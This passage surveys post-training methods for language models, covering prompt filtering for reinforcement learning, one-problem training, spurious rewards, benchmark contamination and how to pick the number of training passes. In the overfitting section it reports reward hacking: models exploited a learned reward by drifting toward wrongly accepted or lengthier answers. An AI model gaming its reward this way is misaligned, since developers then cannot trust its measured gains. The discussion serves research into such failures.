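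Most recipes filter the prompts before reinforcement learning, using the model they are about to train. Motif Technologies took most of its candidate prompts from a public pool of 92,000, sampled five responses to each, and kept the prompts with one to four right answers. For instruction-following, it allowed at most two. *VeriGraph* (2026) kept prompts with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.8 over eight attempts, and *Act Wisely* (2026) kept any prompt with both right and wrong answers among eight attempts.

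Five attempts give only a rough estimate of whether a prompt is worth keeping. Under the Motif rule, a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all five attempts and dropping out. But 57% of its groups of eight would have contained both correct and incorrect responses, so the filter discards many prompts the model could have learned from immediately, and more that would have become useful later. *Falcon-H1R* (2026), a report on a reasoning model, describes discarding problems the model always solved but keeping a reduced number of those it never solved. The developers also removed unsolved problems on which at least four responses gave the same answer, presumably because such agreement suggests that the reference answer is wrong.

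Pass rates change during training, so a filter based on them also goes out of date. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) started with 20,701 examples, then filtered the rest of its data with intermediate checkpoints to match the difficulty to the model's current ability. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) chose prompts during training from their past pass rates, then rechecked them. Most of the prompts that the second check rejected had become easy.

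The DAPO recipe avoids the estimate by sampling more groups than it needs during training and discarding those whose responses all get the same reward. This is accurate but takes a lot of compute, since at a success rate of 0.95 it samples about three groups for each useful one. Filtering beforehand takes less compute when a developer uses the prompts many times, because the developer checks them only once.

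### What overfitting looks like

A program that checks only the final answer would reward a model for remembering the answer to a training problem. The model's success rate would then rise on training prompts without a matching rise on new ones. Li and colleagues' ordinary PPO run shows little sign of this. Over its last 300 steps, the success rate on training prompts rose from 52.2% to 55.8%, and accuracy on two held-out mathematics contests rose by about one point each. By then the run had visited each prompt five or six times, and the model still failed on 44% of its attempts, partly because more than a quarter of its responses hit the length limit. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand fixed solutions would have memorized nearly all of them after a few more passes.

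Loss of variety is a more common problem. Reinforcement learning makes a model repeat what worked, so its responses to a prompt become more alike. In the same PPO run, entropy fell from 0.32 to 0.25 over 300 steps. Çağatan and colleagues found that entropy fell faster with more passes over each batch. A model that always tries the same approach produces more groups whose responses all agree, and it stops finding solutions to problems it can't yet solve.

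Easy prompts may add to this, which could explain why *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) warns that they cause overfitting and reduce exploration. When seven of eight responses are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others only 0.38, so the update mostly penalizes the one response that did something different.

Exploiting a learned reward is the most serious form, and it can happen without repeated text. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the answer checker with a frozen network trained to predict whether a response would be correct. Among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, the network gave longer ones lower scores. When they used the raw score as the reward, the model stopped reasoning. When they partly corrected the score for length, the model's accuracy on a mathematics contest rose above that of the run with real answer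 checks, then fell below it.

Turning the corrected score into a yes-or-no reward gave stable results, because a response that has already passed gains nothing from a higher score. Even so, the model drifted toward responses that the network wrongly accepted. The share of rewarded responses was at most one percentage point above the true success rate at the start and about five points above it after 300 steps.

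Fresh prompts wouldn't have prevented this, because the flaw was in the reward and the model would have met it on any prompt. The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), says this penalty keeps the model from exploiting the reward model, but it isn't always enough. Çağatan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against a reward model using RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, with a small drift penalty. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 3.5% to 18.2%, but only from 5.2% to 7.3% after a correction for answer length, and its IFEval score fell from 59.6% to 47.0%. When they replaced clipping with their squared penalty, using the same prompts and reward model, the corrected win rate was 11.3% and the IFEval score was 55.6%.

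## How few prompts can reinforcement learning use?

Most of the reinforcement learning runs described so far used tens of thousands of prompts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, used only one prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, an open 1.5-billion-parameter model whose pretraining emphasized mathematics, with GRPO and a program that checked the final answer. They copied the problem 128 times to fill a batch and sampled eight responses to each copy, so every step trained on 1,024 new responses to the same question. A full run of 2,000 steps used about two million responses.

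Training on the best single problem raised the model's score on MATH500 from 36.0% to 73.6% and its average over six mathematics benchmarks from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on 1,209 problems that included this one gave 73.6% and 35.9%, and training on two problems gave 74.8% and 36.6%.

Training on the problem that Wang and colleagues studied most closely worked nearly as well (72.8% and 35.0%). The task is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail, given the pressure at another speed. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is 12.70, but the answer key has 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 58% of attempts and 12.8 in 6%, so at first the checker rewarded only a few badly rounded answers. Correcting the key barely changed the final scores.

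### Improvement after the problem is solved

Before step 100, the model was already solving its one training problem nearly every time, but its test scores kept rising. With the sail problem, the average score on the six benchmarks rose 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With the other problem, a geometry question about a line crossing a circle, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By contrast, in supervised training on a few hundred repeated traces, scores levelled off or fell once the models had memorized the data.

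The late improvement was possible because the success rate never quite reached 100%. A GRPO group whose responses are all right produces no update, but if the model solves the problem 99.5% of the time, about 4% of groups of eight contain a mistake, which is about five of the 128 groups in each step. Those groups produce large updates against the wrong response. Wang and colleagues also included an entropy bonus in the loss, which rewards the model for spreading out its probabilities, so it continues to make some mistakes. Without the bonus, the average hardly improved after step 150. The bonus added 2.3 points, and sampling at a higher temperature added 0.8 more.

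Wang and colleagues conjecture that the bonus pushes the model to try different ways of writing, while training on the solved problem penalizes any that lead to a wrong answer. They haven't tested this directly, but they did rule out grokking as an alternative explanation. In grokking, a network memorizes its data and only much later generalizes, usually with the help of a penalty on large weights, and removing that penalty changed nothing here.

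The model did eventually overfit its one training problem. By step 1,860, its responses to that problem, about a sail, were long strings of words in several languages with the correct calculation mixed in. Its answers to test problems were still readable, and it scored 74% on MATH500.

### Choosing the problem

Wang and colleagues first trained the model on all 1,209 problems for 500 steps, about 53 passes, and recorded its success rate on each problem after every pass. They then ranked the problems by how much this rate varied, so the method needs the full set, with its answers, to find the one problem that can replace it. Training on that problem doesn't save computation either, since it samples as many responses per step as training on the full set.

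The ranking mattered little. The model was trained separately on each of 14 problems from the top, middle and bottom of the list. Its best checkpoint scored 74.0% on MATH500 after training on the problem ranked first and 72.2% after training on the one ranked last. Twelve of the 14 problems brought it to at least 64%. The two exceptions were a problem with a wrong answer in the key (54.0%) and one so hard that the model almost never solved it and so had almost nothing to learn from (45.0%).

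A problem's subject was also a poor predictor of the results. Training on a number theory problem gave 66.1% accuracy on the number theory questions in MATH500, while training on a precalculus problem gave 82.3%. The amount of reasoning a problem requires seems to matter more. When Wang and colleagues shortened the sail problem to "calculate the cube root of 2,048", average accuracy over the six benchmarks fell from 35.0% to 30.0%.

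Later work looked for better ways to choose or write the problem. *Beyond Variance* (2026) uses two problems, one easy and one hard. It picks them by sampling the untrained model's answers to the candidates once, which takes much less computing than a 500-step run. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects did better than any natural one.

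Wang and colleagues had seen a smaller effect of this kind on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Training on the geometry problem raised the model's score from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. They didn't try other subjects with checkable answers, such as programming.

### One problem against many, for the same number of steps

Every run on a given model had the same maximum number of steps and used 128 prompts per step, so the comparison with larger sets changes only the number of different problems. In 2,000 steps, the model trains on a single problem 256,000 times, each of 1,209 problems about 212 times, or each of 7,500 problems about 34 times. The table gives the average over the six benchmarks. The single problem is always the sail problem.

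| Model | Maximum steps | Before | 1 problem | 2 | 4 | 16 | 1,209 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2,000 | 17.6% | 35.0% | 36.6% | 36.0% | – | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 | 22.4% | 40.2% | 41.3% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1,200 | 37.4% | 44.3% | – | 46.8% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Not stated | 2.0% | 15.0% | – | 16.5% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
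| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1,000 | 17.5% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 19.8% | – | 19.8% |

On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the number of problems made almost no difference, and a run on 7,500 problems reached only 36.7%. The other Qwen models in the table did better with more problems. Training on one problem gave the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B about 65% of the gain from the full set, and the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 about 59%. But 16 problems gave all three models at least about 90% of the gain. The distilled model also began to get worse after about 100 steps on one problem, and kept improving for longer on four or 16. The experiment therefore gives better support for training on 16 problems than on one.

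The choice of problems mattered somewhat at this size. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 16 top-ranked problems gave 42.5% and 16 random ones gave 40.2%.

These scores come from checkpoints saved every 20 steps and selected for the best results on the test benchmarks themselves, so differences of a point or two mean little.

The Llama row is the weakest evidence that one problem is enough. One problem did nearly as well as 1,209 only because neither helped much, and almost every Llama run began to get worse within 200 steps. A GRPO run in an October 2026 paper, discussed below, raised the MATH500 score of the base version of the same Llama model from 46% to 59%.

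Other studies that vary the number of prompts are harder to interpret. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on about 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 chat prompts for 15 passes each. These runs took 15, 30 and 60 sampling steps, so the run with the most prompts also had four times as many steps as the run with the fewest.

### Do the rewards need to be right?

If training on one problem can work as well as training on a thousand, the problems themselves may contribute very little. In *Spurious Rewards*, which Wang also co-wrote, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this by making the rewards worse. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on a large set of mathematics problems, varying only what earned a reward. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500.

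| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer among 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| The correct answer, with one training problem | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss decided) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Training on one problem gained only 4.6 points more than the coin tosses did, so most of its gain may not come from what the model learns from that problem.

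In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to GRPO's clipping. With random rewards, a token's advantage is unrelated to the token, so increases and decreases in its probability should cancel out. Clipping can upset this balance after the first update on a batch. With the usual range of 0.2, if a token starts with a probability of 0.9, clipping stops the updates from lowering it further once it reaches 0.72 but never stops them from raising it, because the upper limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Tokens that the model already favors can therefore become even more likely under random rewards.

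The habit they studied was writing Python code in the middle of a solution, without running it. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers did this, and those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. With random rewards, the share rose above 90%. If those accuracies stayed the same, a 90% share would give a score of about 58%, a gain of 8 points, and even a 100% share would give a gain of less than 12. So the increase in code use can explain at most about half of the 21-point gain, unless training also made the answers with code more accurate.

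Other researchers disagree about the cause. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues gave GRPO a choice between two equally good actions and found that it drifted toward the one the starting model preferred, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, did not, which supports the idea of a built-in bias. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training on random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the model's predictions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review from October, describes another objection, that the clipping bias is too small to matter and the gains depend on the starting model's strength. It concludes that the question is still open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

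Random rewards rarely helped models from other families, and Llama and OLMo 2 models either did not improve or got worse. Shao and colleagues also reran the one-problem method on ten models for 100 steps, and found large gains on the Qwen models and often none on the others.

Wang and colleagues' experiments show that the reward matters, at least on the smaller model. They changed the answer key of the sail problem and recorded the best MATH500 score of each run. The original key gave 74.8%. A wrong answer that the model could learn to give, 4, gave 57.0%. A six-digit number that the model never guessed gave 64.4%, about the same as training on the entropy bonus alone (63.4%). So rewarding a wrong answer that the model can learn is worse than giving no reward.

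### Test questions the model had seen

The strongest objection to these gains comes from *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), which attributes the odd results to contamination, meaning that the MATH500 test questions were in the model's pretraining data. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of MATH500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

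*Reasoning or Memorization?* then repeated the reward experiments on RandomCalculation, a set of newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random and wrong rewards made training unstable, and inverting the correct rewards made performance collapse.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the questions that one of Shao and colleagues' models got right only after training on uninformative rewards. On MATH500, the model had become better at completing these questions from partial text, a sign of contamination. It had not become better at this on LiveMathBench, a separate set of mathematics questions, where its accuracy improved only slightly. The newer Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of contamination, while Llama and OLMo models showed none.

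*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that the evidence of contamination concerns only test sets such as MATH500, and that its own training problems don't overlap with the data used to build the Qwen models. Neither point makes the MATH500 scores more reliable.

AIME 2025, one of Wang and colleagues' six benchmarks, contains problems written after the Qwen2.5 models' training data ends. Training on the sail problem raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on it from 4.6% to 7.1%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 6.7% to 10.8%. Each gain is about one extra problem out of 30. The larger model reached 14.6% after training on all 1,209 problems. Shao and colleagues also found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on this benchmark, where other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These differences are small and noisy, but they suggest that informative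 rewards and more problems matter more on questions the model hasn't seen.

Contamination affects the comparison between training on one problem and training on 1,209 less than it affects the size of the gains, because both runs were evaluated on the same tests. It could still hide a difference between the runs if both mostly helped the model recall answers.

### How much is formatting?

Like the base models that Kopiczko and colleagues fine-tuned on long traces, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B often failed to finish. About 40% of its responses to MATH500 ended in repetition, against 2% for the Llama model. To measure how much of their gain came from fixing this, Wang and colleagues rewarded any response that put an answer in the requested box, right or wrong. With the sail problem alone, this raised MATH500 accuracy to 65.4% and the average to 29.2%. These gains were 80% and 67% as large as those from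 rewarding the correct answer. For five of the 14 problems they tried, rewarding the correct answer gave lower MATH500 accuracy than this format reward did with the sail problem.

They offer two replies. First, the improvement doesn't come only from putting an existing answer in a box. Another model, QwQ-32B, looked for the right answer anywhere in the response, and its scores agreed closely with the checker's both before and after training. Second, training with the format reward scores 7.4 points lower on MATH500 and 5.8 lower on average than training with the problem's correct answer, and the same gap appears with 1,209 problems. The correct answer therefore still adds a real gain, though a much smaller one.

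Changing the prompt can produce some of the same improvement without any training. Wang and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the sail problem with a solution the model had written itself, and its average rose from 22.4% to 37.4%, against 40.2% after reinforcement learning on the problem. The worked example helped the 1.5-billion-parameter model much less (25.5%, against 35.0% after reinforcement learning). *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the group behind the random-reward paper, describes a prompt irrelevant to the task that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 by 19.4 points.

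Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including the one-example and random-reward papers. They found that most of them reported scores before training that were well below the official figures for the same Qwen models, which makes it hard to tell how much the training improved the models. A fair test would compare the trained and untrained models, each with its best prompt.

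### What the training changes in the model

Wang and colleagues see their result as evidence that the ability was already in the base model, since one problem can teach very little mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine this and similar claims in *Mirage or Method?* and propose that such results depend on how well the model can already do the task, measured by the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. The table above is consistent with this, since training on one problem came closest to matching training on the full set for the two base models specialized in mathematics.

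To study how reinforcement learning changes the text a model writes, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (*What RL Brings to Reasoning*, October 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 problems. This raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the untrained model write the solutions, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy to 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training.

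The first change was always that the trained model began its solution with "Alright". Forcing the untrained model to begin that way, with no other help, raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which achieved 35% of the gain. The later changes added another 5.2 points. In the solutions examined, three-quarters of these later changes were ordinary changes of wording, and simple rules couldn't reproduce their benefit. Trained models often write "Wait", but forcing the untrained model to write it at fixed kinds of places cut its accuracy to 4.5%.

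This makes the one-problem result easier to understand. Any problem could teach a model to open its solutions in a particular way, and two million attempts at one problem contain many small decisions about what to write next. But the later choices depend on context, and it is less obvious that a model could learn them all from a single problem. Zhang and colleagues didn't analyze a model trained on one problem, which would be a useful next experiment.

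They also tested whether the base model could already solve the problems, by giving both models 256 attempts at each one. The base model solved 61.6% at least once and the trained model 61.4%. By that measure, training made right answers more frequent but didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve. The combination of the two models solved 67.5%, significantly more than the trained model but not clearly more than the base model. The trained model's choices may therefore be more useful than its own scores suggest, although Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't show it learned solutions the base model lacked.

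## How can one tell when to stop?

Nobody can yet calculate the right number of passes in advance. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) derives an optimal stopping time, which favors few passes because an error term grows as training changes the model. According to the paper, however, this time can't be computed directly in practice. Developers therefore train the model, measure something and use the result to decide when to stop.

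Developers can choose from five main measures for deciding when to stop. One, the guard test, checks an ability that they aren't training but want the model to keep.

| Measure | What it costs | Where it suits | How it has misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Running the model over held-out answers | Choosing a learning rate; classifiers | Rose while InstructGPT's answers improved |
| Training token accuracy | Running the model over some training answers | Supervised fine-tuning on long traces | Stayed at 100% while Qwen3-4B's scores fell |
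| Held-out preference accuracy | Scoring both responses in held-out pairs | Reward models | Kept rising in DPO after the win rate had peaked |
| Task score | Writing and grading new answers | Every stage, especially DPO and reinforcement learning | Rose early in DPO partly because answers got longer |
| Guard test | Writing and grading answers to a second benchmark | Any model that needs its general abilities | Can look fine until a later stage of training |

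Token accuracy takes the least computing, and Kopiczko and colleagues calculated it on only 200 training traces. It can show that a model has nothing left to memorize, but it can't rank models that have all reached 100%. Preference accuracy also takes little computing, but it needs many held-out pairs. At 70% accuracy, 1,000 pairs give a standard error of 1.4 points, so a one-point fall between passes could be chance. Preference accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the margins, and it can go out of date. Meta's reward models, for example, predicted the next month's comparisons little better than chance.

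Validation loss is also a poor way to compare different models. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, untuned Llama models had a lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some of the customer tasks, yet the judge gave the Llama models lower scores.

A guard test has to resemble the tasks the model might get worse at. Besides IFEval, the same study tested each model on the three customer tasks it hadn't been trained on. After the longest runs, scores on those tasks were 0.05 to 0.44 below the untuned model's, so a developer whose model does several jobs should test all of them.

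### When the lowest loss is a good choice

Choosing the pass with the lowest validation loss worked well in one recent study, *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Fithian, Skobelev and Han, 2026). Its method, DRY-SFT, is meant to improve coverage, which measures whether a model solves a programming problem at least once in many attempts. The model first writes five solutions to each problem in sequence, with each prompt including the earlier solutions and asking for a different one. It is then fine-tuned on every solution, right or wrong, with the earlier attempts removed from the prompt.

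The experiment used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that could already follow instructions. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 85.1% to 96.0%, while the success rate of a single attempt fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.5%.

To choose the number of passes, they held out 10% of the problems, trained for five passes and kept the model with the lowest validation loss. They split the data by problem because the five solutions to a problem are often similar, so a random split would have put near-copies in both sets. They then checked the choice by measuring coverage after each of the first three passes. On MBPP+, another set of programming problems, the loss was lowest after one pass.

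| Passes | Validation loss, HumanEval+ | Coverage, HumanEval+ | Coverage, MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.409 | 95.7% | 88.4% |
| 2 | 0.389 | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 0.444 | 95.5% | 87.2% |
| 5 | 0.501 | – | – |

On both benchmarks, the pass with the lowest loss was also among the best for coverage. Holding out 30% of the problems instead of 10% led to the same choices. But coverage differs little between the second and third passes, by about one problem on HumanEval+ and by 1.2 points on MBPP+ (95% interval 0.1 to 2.4). The paper's main results give 87.4% for MBPP+ at the chosen pass, a point below the figure in the table, so separate runs may differ by about as much as neighboring passes do.

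Held-out loss probably worked as a stopping signal here partly because the goal was to solve a problem within 100 attempts. The growing certainty that raises the loss makes a model's attempts more alike, which does little harm when it gives one answer but more when it gets 100. The model also wrote the training solutions itself, so the held-out answers were in wording it might use.

This can't be the whole explanation, because coverage and loss rose together in the grid experiment on long reasoning traces. Olmo 3 solved 40.1% of problems at least once after one pass and 73.7% after 32 passes, although its validation loss had risen substantially. Unlike Fithian and colleagues' model, which could already finish its programs, Olmo 3 started out unable to finish most of its answers, and learning to finish probably outweighed any loss of variety.

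### When reinforcement learning comes next

Variety also matters for a model that will go on to reinforcement learning, because a group of identical attempts gives no training signal. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters on reasoning traces, then trained them with GRPO and measured the results on seven mathematics benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in the score after GRPO.

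Extra passes were one cause of the mismatch between scores before and after reinforcement learning. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model scored better after eight passes of fine-tuning than after two, but worse once both versions had gone through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning substantially raised a Qwen3 model's score, but more of it led to worse final results. However, in most of the experiments, two passes over half the examples beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

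Kang and colleagues found two measures that predict results after reinforcement learning better than the ordinary score does. One is the validation loss, which rose with repeated passes over the data. Models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. The other is the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Using these measures instead of the ordinary score raised the share of variation in those results that could be explained by up to 0.5. Kang and colleagues suggest discarding any model that has both a lower score and a higher loss than another, so that fewer models go through the compute-heavy reinforcement learning stage.

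### Comparing numbers of passes fairly

The easiest way to compare numbers of passes is to train once and save the model after each pass, but every model except the last is saved before the learning rate has finished decaying. For example, eight passes over 1,000 examples in batches of 16 take 500 updates. If the learning rate warms up over the first 50 updates and then follows a cosine curve to zero, it is at 99.8% of its peak after one pass, 93% after two and 59% after four.

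Models saved midway through a run with a decaying learning rate will tend to look worse than models from shorter runs that finished, because they have missed the small steps at the end. Comparing the two makes extra passes look more useful than they are. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* trained Qwen3-8B for one pass with LoRA and found that, at the paper's recommended learning rate, a decaying rate gave a lower validation loss than a constant one in all six comparisons, by 0.045 on average. The constant rate helped only when the chosen rate was too low.

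All the checkpoints that Fithian and colleagues compared came from one five-pass run. Their comparison shows which checkpoint to keep from that run, but a separate two-pass run might have done better than any of them. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), every checkpoint came from a six-pass schedule, and by the schedule's formula the learning rate was still at 96% of its peak after the first pass.

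A constant learning rate removes the problem, because a model saved after one pass is then the same as one trained for one pass. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026), a report on a 4-billion-parameter model, used a constant rate with no warm-up. Between the first and ninth passes, the model's score rose from 43.1% to 55.0% on GPQA and from 13.1% to 18.1% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. However, long runs at a constant rate have damaged general abilities more than runs whose rate decayed.

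Even with a separate schedule for each run, other things change along with the number of passes.

- **Updates.** Nine passes in the Dory run made 32,400 updates and one pass made 3,600, so the gain could come from longer training of any kind. Fithian and colleagues met the same problem when they varied the number of solutions per problem. With ten solutions, training took about 308 updates on HumanEval+, against 62 with two, and they couldn't tell whether the longer chains or the extra updates had lowered single-attempt success.
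- **Batch size.** Larger batches mean fewer updates per pass, as in the Rufus-Air run.
- **The choice of examples.** Because Kopiczko and colleagues nested their subsets, every run with many passes would have benefited if the first few hundred traces happened to be unusually good. The damage from drilling in Sheikh's experiments also depended heavily on which problems the model trained on.
- **The output limit.** On an arithmetic task, Sheikh's models solved 19.5 to 27.6 points more problems within 16,384 tokens than within 4,096. Since extra passes often change the length of answers, a tight limit can favor one number of passes over another.

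A rule that stops training automatically can stop it too soon. Many developers use a "patience" rule, which ends training when a measure hasn't improved for a set number of passes. *Don't stop me now* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with finishing the run and choosing a checkpoint afterwards, using small networks on 26 tabular datasets and larger ones on images, all for classification. Choosing afterwards by the target metric, such as accuracy, often worked as well as choosing by loss, or better. Under the patience rule, the target metric sometimes led to worse choices than loss did, probably because accuracy moves in jumps and can stay flat for several passes before it improves. Sharp drops in performance, like those at some late checkpoints in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, could also trigger the rule too soon.

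### Noise in the scores

If a model solves a share $p$ of $n$ problems, with one attempt at each, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model scores 40% on the 30 problems of one year's AIME, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 30}$, or about 9 points, so a second model that scores 50% may be no better. For the same score on the 198 questions of GPQA, the standard error is 3.5 points.

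Sampling 16 answers to each problem helps less than it seems to. If the model had a 40% chance of solving each problem, the standard error would fall to 2.2 points. But if it always solves 12 of the problems and never solves the other 18, more samples add no information, and the score still depends on which 30 problems the contest included. Two models that answer the same problems share this source of error, so it is better to compare them problem by problem. Results also vary between training runs, and measuring that variation requires a second run with a different random seed, because sampling more answers from one model can't reveal it.

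Noise also inflates the score of whichever model comes out best. If four models are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score will on average be about 3 points too high.

### A plan for 1,000 examples

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training examples and 400 further prompts with reference answers, and wants a model that does one task but still follows general instructions. At a batch size of 16, a pass takes 62.5 updates, so separate runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 passes take about 63, 125, 250 and 500 updates. Each run starts from the same model and has its own learning-rate warm-up and decay. Together the runs take 15 passes, less than twice as many as the longest run alone.

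The developer uses 200 of the held-out prompts to compare the runs and saves the other 200 for the end. Before training, they decide how large a drop in general ability they will accept, say 10 points on IFEval. These invented results show how the measures could disagree.

| Passes | Updates | Training token accuracy | Validation loss | Task score (200 prompts) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
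| 0 | 0 | 64% | 1.20 | 41% | 78% |
| 1 | 63 | 71% | 0.92 | 58% | 77% |
| 2 | 125 | 77% | 0.87 | 66% | 75% |
| 4 | 250 | 91% | 0.98 | 71% | 71% |
| 8 | 500 | 99% | 1.33 | 72% | 53% |

The loss is lowest after two passes, but the task score is highest after eight. Eight passes break the limit on IFEval and beat four passes by only two prompts out of 200, so the developer can rule them out.

That leaves two passes or four. If the two task scores are treated as independent, the standard error of their difference is 4.6 points, nearly as large as the 5-point gap. But suppose a prompt-by-prompt comparison shows that only the four-pass model succeeded on 20 prompts and only the two-pass model succeeded on 10. The standard error of the gap is then 2.7 points. Four passes are probably better, and a second seed for both runs would take six more passes of training. If the four-pass model scores higher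 again, the developer chooses four passes and reports the score on the 200 unused prompts. If it doesn't, the developer chooses two passes, which lose less general ability.

If eight passes had been clearly best and within the IFEval limit, more passes might do better still, and the developer should try 16. If the developer could collect another 1,000 examples, four passes over all 2,000 would make the same 500 updates as eight passes over the original 1,000, so comparing the two runs would show whether the new examples were worth collecting. If the model will be trained further, the developer should put the two- and four-pass models through a short version of that later training and compare them again before choosing.
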